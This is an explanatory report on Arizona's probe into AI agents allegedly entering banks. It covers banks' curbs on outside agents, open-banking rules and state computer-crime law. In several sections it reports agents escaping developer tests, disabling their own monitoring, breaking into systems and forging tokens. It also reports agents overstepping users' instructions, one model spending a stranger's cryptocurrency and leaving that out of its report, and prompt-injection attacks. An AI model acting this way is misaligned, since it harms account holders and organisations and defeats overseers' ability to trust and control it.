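The date of any bank intrusion could matter a great deal. If it happened before July, OpenAI could say with some plausibility that it did not expect its agents to break into other organisations. After calling the episode a warning shot, it could hardly say that about a similar escape. Its best defence would then be that it took reasonable precautions and they failed.

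### Testing before release

A developer could also argue that dangerous tests protect the public. If it never checks whether a model can break into computers, it may find out only when a criminal uses the model to do so. OpenAI comes close to this argument when it warns that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. Anyone can download an open-source model, so its developer cannot withdraw it or watch how people use it. The claim that the value of testing should count in a developer's favour when a test goes wrong is an inference from OpenAI's position.

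The Republican attorneys general answered part of this when they asked OpenAI to halt its most advanced hacking tests, and Bonta objects to how the company ran them. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts say basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents. If the experts are right, OpenAI could have learned what its models could do without exposing anyone else to them.

The argument still has some legal value because recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, and a test that helps a company fix a dangerous model is easier to justify than one that only helps it beat a competitor. But the argument could apply only to an agent that escaped from a test, not to a finished product working in a customer's account.

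### The customer's password

If the agents in Arizona's banks were using delegated access, the developers' natural defence is that customers authorised it. A person who gives an agent a password and asks it to pay a bill has chosen to give it access, much as they might with a relative. No AI company has publicly made this argument in reply to Mayes, so it too is an inference, but it is probably the best defence available for everyday use of agents.

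Developers' rules for their own products both help and hurt their reply. When OpenAI launched Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025, it said it had trained the agent to decline banking transactions and to let the user take over when a site asked for a password. In August 2025, Anthropic began testing a version of Claude that worked inside the Chrome browser, and blocked it from financial-services websites. In December 2025, Google said its agent in Chrome would ask the user's permission before opening sites that handle banking transactions, and again before making a payment. Companies change such rules often, and these may no longer apply.

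A customer who approved a payment after seeing a warning can hardly say that the agent acted alone. But the warnings also show that developers thought bank accounts were risky for agents to use, and a prosecutor could use them to prove that a company knew of the danger. If an agent entered a bank's website even though its developer had tried to block it, the customer's consent would not explain why the block failed.

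The other attorneys general have concentrated on break-ins with stolen passwords, so their letters do not really address passwords that customers shared willingly. Mayes could reply that permission has limits, which makes the defence much weaker for an agent that exceeds them. She could also argue that the bank's permission counts as well as the customer's, which is a disputed point of law.

### Punishing disclosure

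The last argument is that companies will disclose less if prosecutors punish them for what they disclose. This is again an inference, though OpenAI has prepared for it by stressing that its disclosures are voluntary. California's lawsuit gives the argument some support, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports about agents disabling their monitoring. The figure of more than 80 incidents also came from the company. A lawyer at another AI developer could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

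Prosecutors can answer that OpenAI was not especially forthcoming before they got involved, and cite the German wiki as an example. Also, if disclosure protected a company from prosecution, any developer could escape responsibility for a serious crime by announcing it first.

As a compromise, the US Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential safety programme, but it does not extend this protection to crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer that reported a near miss, but probably not one whose agent had emptied a bank account.

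Mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it supports, would also weaken the argument, because a company that must report an incident cannot lawfully keep quiet to avoid trouble. Disclosure is most at risk for odd behaviour that no reporting law covers, such as a model searching the internet for other people's keys. Researchers need to hear about such cases early, but prosecutors have the least reason to bring charges over them if nobody was harmed.

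## The banks' objection to outside agents and the case for customer choice

Large US banks do not consider a customer's permission enough to let an AI agent into an account. Since October 2026, at least five banks and brokerages have said or indicated that they restrict outside agents, even those acting for a customer.

### Which banks have restricted agents

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, set out the bank's position on 13 October while discussing its quarterly results, according to *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026). He said that admitting any outside agent that turned up would be "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". Within days, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) described similar limits at two more of the largest banks. The October Reuters report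 on the blocks followed a few days later, and Dunya News carried it as *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026).

| Institution | Restriction | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No outside agents inside its systems until its own protective tools are ready | Dimon's remarks, in Albu |
| Bank of America | Limited access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises | CNBC interview, in Albu |
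| Citi | No outside agent may log in to a customer's account or make transactions there | The bank's statement, in Albu |
| Morgan Stanley | Outside agents blocked from its platforms | An unnamed source, in Dunya News |
| Charles Schwab | "Unauthorized" agents blocked | Its chief executive, in Dunya News |

Chastain (2026), in *Major Banks Restrict AI Agents Amid Fears of Unauthorized Transactions*, adds Wells Fargo to the list. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo all have large branch networks in Arizona, so their national policies affect many customers there.

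JPMorgan and Bank of America present their policies as temporary, while Citi's reads like a permanent rule. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said he gets a daily count of blocked agents and that it is "not many", because few people use agents for their finances yet.

### Why banks object

Banks' first difficulty is telling a customer from a program. Their fraud checks compare each login with the customer's usual patterns, such as device, location and typing speed. An agent running on a developer's servers can look like a thief's software, while one running in the customer's own browser can look like the customer. Two industry leaders quoted in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) said that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. Relaxing those checks to let helpful agents through would also help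 criminals.

Even a bank that recognises an agent may not know what the customer asked it to do. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes this problem for shopping agents, where the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. If the customer then complains about a $900 purchase, the bank cannot check whether the spending limit was $100 or $1,000.

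Under the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E, a consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer usually loses no more than $50, and the bank bears the rest. But the regulation generally does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the login details to the person who made it, even if that person went further than the customer wanted. A person in the banking industry made much the same point to Reuters about customers who share passwords with agents. On that reading, the customer bears the loss if an agent makes a transfer the customer did not want.

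Banks still have reasons to worry. Regulation E uses the word "person", and how that word applies to software is unsettled. If a thief stole a customer's password from the agent's developer, the bank would probably have to refund the money, because the customer never gave the thief the password. Regulators may also object to banks passing losses on to customers. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining banks' liability policies on agents, including whether those policies are unfair.

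Another concern is the "rogue agents" that Dimon warned could number in the thousands. An agent can go wrong even when its customer's instructions are sound. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides commands in a web page or email that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them. A person can fall for a fake invoice too, but one successful trick might work on every customer's copy of the same agent. In September, Revell (2026) reported in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that a coalition of global banks also feared shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security.

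Banks also cite their online-banking agreements, which commonly bar customers from sharing passwords and so in effect require them to log in themselves. A bank can enforce such a term by blocking the agent or closing the account, but whether breaking it is a crime is disputed.

### Three ways to let an agent in

How far this objection holds depends on how the agent gets into the customer's account. In the simplest method, the customer types a username and password into the agent's app, or logs in and then lets the agent take over the browser. If the bank texts a one-time code, the customer passes that on too. The agent then reads the screen and clicks buttons, as a person would.

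Companies have used a version of this, known as screen scraping, for years to collect account data. Its weakness is that the password gives access to the whole account, so an agent asked to read one balance can usually also see old statements, add a payee or send money. The bank can't shut off the agent's access separately from the customer's, and the customer may have to change the password to cut the agent off for good.

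The second way is read-only access through the bank's data interface, a channel that the bank builds for other companies' software. It typically works like this:

1. The customer chooses a bank in the app, and the app opens the bank's own login page.
2. The customer logs in there, so the app never sees the password.
3. The bank asks which accounts and what information to share.
4. The bank issues a token, a long string of characters that works as a key for that app and that information only.
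5. The app sends the token with each request, and the bank returns the data.

The interface has no command for moving money, so an agent using it cannot pay anyone. The bank knows which company is making each request, can keep a record of every request and can cancel one token without affecting the customer's other services. Citi bans agents from logging in but still lets customers share limited, read-only information with certain providers, so its ban does not cover all AI tools. An assistant with this access could warn the customer that a bill is due, but the customer would have to pay it.

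A permission token can also cover payments. For example, the customer might approve a payment of up to $200 to one electricity company before Friday. The bank, or a payment network working with it, records those limits and issues a token tied to them. When the agent asks to pay the company $180, the bank checks the request against the limits and sends the money. If the agent asks for $2,000 or names another recipient, the bank refuses. The bank can also ask the customer to confirm on a phone before sending any money.

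Payment companies have been building systems along these lines. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records of what the customer approved. Consistent with this approach, Bank of America says it wants a human to approve money leaving an account and is working with agent providers so that customers can trace funds an agent has moved.

Banks worry that they can see an agent's spending but not the customer's instruction. A permission token would address this by giving the bank a record of both. An agent could still pay a fraudulent bill within the token's limits, but those limits would cap the damage, which a shared password cannot do. The banks' security case is therefore strong against passwords but much weaker against limited tokens, and a bank that refused both would need a reason other than security.

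### What banks stand to lose

One possible reason for the banks' objection is money. Meta launched an AI assistant called Muse in September 2026, and according to Albu it added to fears that such software could move customers' idle cash to accounts with better interest rates. US checking accounts pay 0.1% on average. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned in a report that AI assistants could automatically move cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. At 3.3%, a customer with $10,000 would earn about $330 a year instead of $10.

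JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because people and businesses keep some of the money on hand to pay bills. Still, the threat is large enough to give the banks a strong motive to object to outside agents, and US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits.

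The Apollo economist argued that losing low-interest deposits could also affect the wider financial system, because banks use them to fund loans. Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. But blocking agents because they might get customers a better rate is very different from blocking them because they might empty customers' accounts.

Critics can also point to earlier disputes over data sharing. When JPMorgan opposed a federal data-sharing rule in 2024, its spokesperson called the rule "open season for more fraud and scams", according to Banking Dive. In 2025, the bank sought fees from Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, and said that only 13% of data requests to its systems came from customers making transactions. The two companies then agreed on paid access, as PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) recounts. Today's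 blocks on agents could end the same way, with banks charging for approved agents' access. The fees might cover real costs, but a bank that controls access can also use them to make a rival's service more expensive.

### The case for customer choice

Financial technology firms, or fintechs, hold that customers may choose who acts for them, whether an accountant, a relative with power of attorney or a program. On this view, a bank should not overrule that choice, especially when it sells a competing service.

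People with little time or financial knowledge could benefit considerably. The Daily Upside's *CFPB Rewrites Open Banking Rule as Banks Feud with Fintechs* lists better rates, better credit terms and easier product comparison among the hoped-for gains from data sharing. An agent could compare accounts and also do the tedious work of switching.

FDATA, a trade group for companies that access financial data with customers' permission, wants regulators to read "representative" broadly and keep data access free. It argues in its comment letter that banks already recover the cost through account fees, lending and other income. Penny Lee, head of the Financial Technology Association, called efforts to delay the federal rule and charge for data "unlawful, anti-competitive, and contrary to the public interest", according to Dodd Frank Update. Consumer advocates have also supported the rule. They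 and the fintechs see it as a consumer right that promotes competition, according to PYMNTS's *Data Aggregators Push Secure Access as Rule 1033 Rewrite Looms*.

These statements are about apps that read data, so they only indirectly show what the same groups think about agents that spend money. The comparison with an accountant is also limited, because an accountant has a name, a professional reputation and usually insurance, and a bank can find out who holds a power of attorney. An unidentified program using the customer's password offers none of this. The fintechs' argument is much stronger for agents that identify themselves and accept limits on what they can do.

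Customers are cautious too. In a PYMNTS survey, only 35% of consumers would let an agent access their saved payment details. That is a reason to ask for clear consent, but it hardly justifies refusing the customers who would give it. Lawyers expect the blocks to end up in court, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial-services attorneys think agents could test the limits of existing consumer-protection law.

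### Section 1033

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, is the closest thing to a federal right to use an outside agent. It requires banks to give consumers information about their accounts on request, under Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rules. Saul Ewing's *Open Call* explains that the law's definition of a consumer includes "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Congress almost certainly meant people and companies, so a developer would do better to present itself, rather than its software, as the representative.

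In October 2024, the CFPB completed a rule to put the right into practice. The CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) would require banks to make data available to customers and to third parties that customers authorise, and would impose privacy duties on those third parties. The rule barred banks from charging for this access and encouraged companies to use data interfaces instead of shared passwords.

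Banking groups sued on the day the CFPB released the rule. The Bureau's new leadership under President Trump decided to reconsider it, and on 29 October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky put the compliance dates on hold until the Bureau finishes its review. The court found that the banks were likely to win on several claims, according to Orrick's *District court halts CFPB from enforcing Section 1033 rule* (2025).

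The two sides disagree mainly about who counts as a representative and who pays. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule* reports that banks wanted to allow access only to fintechs with a fiduciary relationship to the customer, meaning a legal duty to put the customer's interests first. Few AI developers would want that duty for a general-purpose agent. At the time, people in the industry did not expect the CFPB to require it.

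In August 2026, the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review, the latest known step, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the Bureau had been considering whether to let banks charge after a certain number of free requests. Experts quoted in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) predicted that either banks or fintechs would sue, depending on the fees. The CFPB has to publish a proposal and take public comments before it can finish a new rule. As of late 2026, the right remains in the statute, but banks face no federal deadline for building the interfaces.

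States may act first. Two matching bills in New York would require financial institutions to build such an interface, though both were still in committee in June, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* (2026).

Even if fully implemented, section 1033 would settle only part of the dispute over agents. It gives customers a right to information but does not require a bank to let software log in as the customer or send payments. A developer could rely on it for an agent that reads balances, but would need other grounds for one that pays bills.

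### Banks' own agents

Banks have also become warier of the agents they run themselves. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), published on 23 November, reports that several banks set up internal teams to examine their own systems after the Hugging Face break-in. The article relies on unnamed banking and industry sources.

Some banks now separate their agents from critical systems and restrict the agents' credentials. They are also limiting how long an agent can keep working, keeping passwords and records out of its reach, and isolating test environments from day-to-day operations. They are preparing backup plans to keep the work going if they have to shut an agent down. One source told Reuters that the break-in had discouraged banks from adopting the newest models.

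These limits are fairly good evidence that the banks' security worries are sincere. Blocking an outside agent may help a bank keep deposits, but slowing down its own software gives it no such advantage. The limits do not show that an outside agent got into a bank, since the sources described them as a response to incidents at technology firms.

Mayes's remarks could also refer to banks' internal agents. Banks can build these on models they buy from AI companies, so a malfunction inside a bank could involve a developer's model without anyone breaking in. But "infiltration" would be an odd word for that, because the bank would have installed the agent itself.

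### Silence on Arizona

No bank or banking association appears to have commented publicly on Arizona's investigation as of early December 2026. Banks have reasons to stay quiet whether or not they found a rogue agent. A bank that found one might not want to alarm its depositors, and might be a witness in the case. If a bank found nothing, as a source said of Morgan Stanley in October, it would gain little by contradicting a prosecutor whose suspicions support the bank's own decision to keep agents out.

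## Did rogue agents enter banks?

AI agents have almost certainly been inside customers' accounts at large US banks. People close to those banks have told reporters so, and several banks have publicly restricted agents. There is much less evidence that any of them was rogue, and no known public report describes an agent escaping from a developer's test environment into a bank. The answer depends largely on which of four kinds of event count as "infiltration".

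### Four events at a Phoenix bank

The differences are easiest to see with one bank in Phoenix and four agents that get into it:

- **Delegated access.** A customer gives an agent her password and asks it to pay a $120 electricity bill, which it does.
- **Overstepping agent.** A customer gives an agent her password and asks for her balance, and the agent also moves $5,000 to another bank that pays better interest.
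- **Escaped agent.** An agent in a developer's hacking test gets out onto the internet, finds a bank employee's password and copies customer records.
- **Criminal use of AI.** A thief tells an agent to log in with stolen passwords and send the customers' money to him.

Only the agent that moved the $5,000 and the one that copied the records went rogue in the ordinary sense. Real cases can fit more than one category. If a criminal takes over the bill-paying agent through prompt injection, the case is partly overstepping and partly crime.

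### The Axios report

The main public evidence is a report published by the news site Axios on 22 October, four weeks before Mayes spoke. In *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, Mills (2026) reported that major US banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts, and that some were attempting actions that appeared to be "independent of user instructions". All the sources who told her that agents had got in were anonymous. They included bank executives, who called the situation horrifying.

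Mills explained that the "unauthorised" cases were "generally" ones in which an agent entered an account with the user's permission and login details. They counted as unauthorised because they broke most banks' rules on logging in. So most of what Axios found was delegated access, like the agent that paid the electricity bill. The headline's word, "unvetted", describes this better than "unauthorised", which makes it sound worse than Mills's account suggests.

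Mills also reported that some banks had tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. The calls are weak evidence of rogue behaviour, since a customer might well ask an agent to phone the bank about a disputed charge. Acting independently of instructions would be overstepping, but according to Mills's sources, many banks cannot tell whether a user directed what an agent did. One executive admitted struggling to tell agents apart, and to distinguish an agent that a customer had authorised from one that had "gone rogue" and got into the account.

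A bank with that problem cannot reliably count rogue agents. It might learn of one from a customer who complained about a strange transfer, but Mills did not report any such complaint. She also did not say how many agents the banks had found, when and in which states, or whether anyone had lost money. She did not name an AI developer, so her article does not explain why Mayes singled out OpenAI.

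The report deserves to be taken seriously because Mills spoke to people at or close to several banks, and the restrictions banks announced in October are consistent with what they told her. But if Mayes was relying on the same kind of information, her office may mostly be investigating cases in which customers shared their passwords.

### What the banks and other reporters said

Morgan Stanley gave the clearest denial. Its spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the bank had seen no unauthorised or rogue agents, as Dunya News reported. The second denial is broader, because an agent that uses a customer's password can break the bank's rules without being rogue. Both statements cover one bank and only what that bank noticed. Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking outside agents, so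 there may have been few to notice.

A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, said only that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. The bank did not deny anything in Mills's article.

Other news organisations soon picked up the story. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) drew largely on the Axios article and an interview with Mills, who said that "in a lot of cases" customers were simply giving an agent their login details. Her remark confirms what she meant, but it comes from the same reporter as the Axios article.

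Two people confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking outside agents. Someone in the industry also told Reuters that some customers had shared their passwords and that banks typically flagged and blocked the resulting transactions. But Reuters cited Axios for the claim that agents had acted independently of their users. There are therefore at least two independent reports of customers giving agents access to their US bank accounts, but only one of agents going beyond what their users had authorized.

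The single report is believable because agents have overstepped elsewhere. In September, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. An agent that does that could do something equally unwelcome with a savings account. These incidents make it likely that an agent will overstep at a bank at some point, but they do not establish that one had done so in Arizona by November 2026.

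### Escaped agents

An escaped agent would be closest to what most people mean by "infiltration". No publicly documented escape by an agent from OpenAI or any other developer is known to have involved a bank.

OpenAI's mid-October disclosures come closer to suggesting that agents entered banks. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the four incidents involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", yet it took months to discover or disclose them. Financial data can also come from sources other than banks, such as tax offices or company registers. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that models looking for public data broke into live systems, forged access tokens and took records that were not public. That sounds more like a government or research database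 than a bank's customer accounts, but this is only a guess.

One of the models described by Kovacs ran out of money for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report on the work. Programmers use test cryptocurrency to try out software, and it normally has no cash value, so the stranger probably lost very little. The behaviour would be much more serious at a bank, where a model that needed money to finish a task and had found a working password could take real money.

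The public cases are also a small part of the total. In September, Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases of model behaviour that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many were not yet public. The total includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies deliberately provoked bad behaviour, and most of the incidents were not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies. But a bank could still be among the undisclosed cases.

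By 26 September, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity" connected with its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). There is no public evidence that an Arizona bank received one of these notices and passed the information to Mayes's office, but that would explain why she is interested in banks and why she named OpenAI.

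OpenAI said at about the same time that the Hugging Face break-in was the most severe case it had found. This is some evidence against a major intrusion at a bank, which would surely have ranked high. However, IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reported that the company was still analysing roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and expected the review to take months.

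### Why a bank might not notice

A bank's silence is limited evidence that no agent entered its systems, because experience in India suggests that victims often don't notice intrusions. In a 15 October notice in its *Advisories*, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency, said AI developers had voluntarily reported that their models had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The models read business records, including personal data and confidential material. None of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions, and all of them learned of them because the developers had reviewed their own records.

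CERT-In did not say whether any of the organisations was a bank, but the methods it described are relevant to banks because they were ordinary. The models found passwords and connection settings that people had left exposed in public code or in an application's configuration, and used cloud accounts that had more permissions than necessary. In some cases, agents found and used the same exposed password in separate operations. A model could avoid a bank's strongest defences by using a working key that one of the bank's suppliers had published by mistake.

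Some of these models did not really have to escape, because an agent with an open internet connection can already reach another organisation's computers. OpenAI acknowledged that in some cases its models had used internet access "in unintended ways" or had lacked ideal restrictions.

Large US banks monitor their systems more closely than most organisations, so they are more likely to catch an intruder. Federal rules also require a bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a sufficiently disruptive computer incident. But those notices are confidential, and an agent that quietly read records might not disrupt anything. The absence of a known case is therefore moderate evidence against a large, damaging intrusion and weak evidence against a small one.

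### Criminals with agents

Criminals' use of agents against banks is much better documented, at least in India. In November 2026, CERT-In warned that attackers were using AI to help make unauthorised payments at banks, other financial firms and companies that handle payments for government bodies or suppliers. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that the attackers altered business records or approval arrangements so that the money went out through the organisation's normal payment process. For example, a thief who changes a supplier's account number before a payment is due does not have to break into the payment system, because the company will approve the payment and send it to the wrong account itself.

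India's cybercrime centre, I4C, described a more direct route, in which attackers entered through unpatched or badly configured servers and then went after the systems that pay out funds automatically. I4C put the unauthorised transactions at several crore rupees (a crore is ten million rupees, or roughly $100,000). CERT-In did not say how much its own cases had cost or who was behind them.

Agents make such attacks faster. In the financially motivated campaign that CERT-In described in October, agent tools cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours. Several agents could work in parallel. Some victims that had not fully repaired their systems suffered a larger attack within days.

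The agents in these cases obeyed the people who ran them, so "rogue" is the wrong word. CERT-In also found attackers using open-source tools, and a thief can connect such a tool to almost any company's language model. The Indian cases are the strongest evidence here that agents have helped take money from financial firms, but they concern another country and provide little reason to investigate OpenAI in particular. If something similar happened at a Phoenix bank, the thief would be the obvious suspect, and prosecutors would need a separate reason to charge the developer.

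### The November outages

Mayes spoke the day after the end of a run of technology failures that lasted from 11 to 17 November, which probably made her remarks sound more alarming than they would have a month earlier. RYT9 told its Thai readers that the failures, which had affected some banks, had added to worries about attacks by AI agents, although nobody had disclosed such a cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), a report for the Associated Press, gave much more ordinary causes.

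| Date in November | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 | Microsoft | Email, Teams and Copilot | A "latent defect" in a network fix |
| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Communications, which grounded flights for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Online banking and payments | A software bug |
| 17 | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
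| 17 | National Security Agency | An internal classified network | Problems during maintenance |

The Associated Press gave both dates for Microsoft's outage in different stories. United Airlines and Marriott had smaller failures in the same week.

JPMorgan's failure is the most relevant here because it involved a bank and came two days before Mayes's press conference. Thousands of people at several banks reported trouble reaching their accounts or using Zelle, a service for sending money between people, according to Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*. Zelle is run by Early Warning Services, an Arizona-based company owned by JPMorgan and several other large banks. But Early Warning Services said the Zelle network was fully operational, and JPMorgan said other banks' transactions were slow only when they involved JPMorgan's systems.

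JPMorgan's spokesman, Joe Evangelisti, blamed a bug in "an on-premise hardware system", meaning equipment at the bank's own sites, and said the problem was "not cyber-related". Microsoft ruled out "AI / agents" as the cause of its outage. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest failures were connected or that criminals had caused them.

Companies have an obvious reason to blame an outage on a software bug rather than a break-in, but a listed bank that knowingly gave investors a false explanation would be taking a serious legal risk. The organisations also gave different and fairly specific causes. An agent needs a bank's systems to be working to read an account or move money, so an outage is a poor sign of infiltration. Mayes did not mention the outages in the remarks that Reuters reported.

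AI's ability to find software flaws contributed indirectly to at least one of the failures, but this did not involve an agent entering any system. AI had recently helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations hurried to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" as expected after that patching, and that this was what had happened at the National Security Agency.

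Chase suffered a cyberattack, which became public on 19 November, the day after Mayes spoke. Boggs (2026) reports in *Chase Bank customers may be affected after hackers access marketing data* that hackers accessed some customers' marketing data, and that the bank said this was unrelated to the outage. If the hackers used AI, the attack would be a criminal use of AI, like the thief's in the Phoenix example, rather than evidence of a rogue agent.

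### Records that would settle the question

A bank's login records are the natural place to start, because they normally show when somebody logged in, from which internet address and device, and what happened next. Digital Transactions (2026), a payments magazine, describes how banks recognise older kinds of bot by their timing, their route through a site and the fact that they do not run on the customer's own device. Even when an agent runs in the customer's own browser, its speed and route through the pages may reveal it, but a bank could easily mistake a slow agent for a person or a hurried person for an agent.

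An identifier would make this much easier. A developer can have its agent attach a digital signature to each request, and the bank can check the signature against a key the developer has published. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT agent, a web-browsing product launched in July 2025. A valid signature is good evidence of whose agent sent the request, but a missing one proves little, because thieves have good reason to leave it out and an escaped agent may never have had one. The signature also does not show what the customer asked the agent to do.

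Investigators need the developer's records to find out why an agent entered an account. These can include the user's instructions, each action the agent took and the website's responses. Suppose a Phoenix bank finds that a program logged in to a customer's account at 2.14 pm and sent $5,000 elsewhere, from an internet address that belongs to an AI developer. The bank may have no other evidence. The developer's records might show that the customer had asked only for her balance, which would mean the agent overstepped. Or she might have told it to put her savings wherever they would earn the most, in which case the transfer followed her instructions. The records could also show that the agent had escaped from a test run with no customer involved, or that a thief was using it to try a list of stolen passwords.

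Investigators should prefer these detailed records to an agent's own summary of its work, since the model that spent a stranger's cryptocurrency did not mention it. They could also check the records against any customer complaint and any recordings of the agent's calls to the bank. For the call-centre cases in the Axios report, a recording and the user's instructions might be enough to show whether the agent had done anything wrong.

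Some cases would remain hard to resolve. A criminal who runs an open-source model on his own computer leaves no activity records with its developer, so investigators would have to find the computer. Records may also be lost over time. OpenAI's usual policy has been to delete a conversation from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. A customer who deleted her chats in October could have led to the deletion of the only record of what she asked her agent to do.

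## Is it illegal for an agent to use a customer's password?

An agent's developer probably commits no crime in Arizona when the agent logs in to a bank with a password the customer willingly gave it. This is less certain if the bank has told the developer to keep the agent out, or if the agent does something the customer never asked for.

Mayes has not named the law she has in mind, but it is most likely computer tampering, Arizona's main computer crime. It fits the word "infiltration", and prosecutors can sometimes prove it without showing that anyone lost money or meant to steal.

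### Arizona's computer-tampering law

The Arizona Legislature's *13-2316. Computer tampering; venue; forfeiture; classification* applies to a person who "acts without authority or who exceeds authorization of use" and does one of eight listed acts, five of which could plausibly describe what an agent does in a bank.

| Conduct | Mental state | Usual felony class | Class if the target is critical infrastructure |
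|---|---|---|---|
| Accessing or altering a computer in order to defraud, or to control property by false pretences | Intent | 3 | 3 |
| Altering, damaging or deleting programs or data | Knowledge | 4 | 2 |
| Introducing a computer contaminant, such as a virus | Knowledge | 4 | 2 |
| Disrupting a service or denying it to authorised users | Recklessness | 4 | 2 |
| Accessing a computer, program or data | Knowledge | 6 | 6 |

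The other three cover harassment, trapping a user on a website, and taking confidential records from public bodies or health-care providers.

Arizona ranks felonies from class 1, which covers murder, down to class 6. For a first offence, the standard prison term is five years for class 2 and one year for class 6, though a judge can often give probation instead. After a conviction for computer tampering, the court must also order the forfeiture of any computer system used in the crime that the defendant owned or was the only one to use. If an AI developer were convicted, this could in theory include its servers.

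Banks count as critical infrastructure under the Arizona Legislature's *13-2301. Definitions*, which covers any computer system involved in services needed for public health, safety or welfare and lists financial institutions among the providers. But the higher charge, a class 2 felony, applies only to altering data, introducing a contaminant or disrupting a service. Copying every customer's records without changing them might therefore be only a class 6 felony, while altering a single account balance could be class 2.

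Arizona defines "access" broadly to include instructing a computer, communicating with it, retrieving data from it or otherwise using its resources. Logging in to read a balance is therefore access. A password is an "access device", and using one without authorisation, or to go beyond authorised access, counts as a "false or fraudulent pretense", which matters for the crime in the table's top row.

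The definitions do not explain "authority" or "authorization", although almost everything about customers' passwords depends on them.

### The customer's permission or the bank's

The statute's wording gives both sides some support. Its definition of a computer contaminant refers to the permission of "the owner of the information, computer system or network". The bank owns the computer system, but the customer has a fair claim to own at least some of the information. She is also an "authorized user", a phrase used in the part about disrupting services, though that doesn't necessarily mean she can authorize somebody else.

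The best argument that the customer's permission counts is that the legislature is unlikely to have wanted the alternative. Paying a bill changes the bank's records, so it alters data in critical infrastructure. If only the bank could authorize that, a man who used his elderly mother's password to pay her electricity bill, at her request but against the bank's terms, could be guilty of a class 2 felony.

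The bank's best argument is that it runs the computers and has to protect every customer on them, so it may block an agent that repeatedly causes problems, even if a customer gave that agent permission to log in.

When interpreting the state's law, Arizona courts may consult decisions on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against unauthorised access to computers, because it covers similar conduct in similar words. Those decisions do not bind state courts on state law, even when they come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose region includes Arizona.

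### Four federal cases

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His login was valid, but his department allowed him to use it only for police work. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the federal law. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A person breaks the law by entering a part of the computer, such as a folder, that is off limits to him. Van Buren was entitled to enter the database, so his bad reason did not make the search a federal computer crime. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can put part of a computer off limits, or whether a contract or written policy can too.

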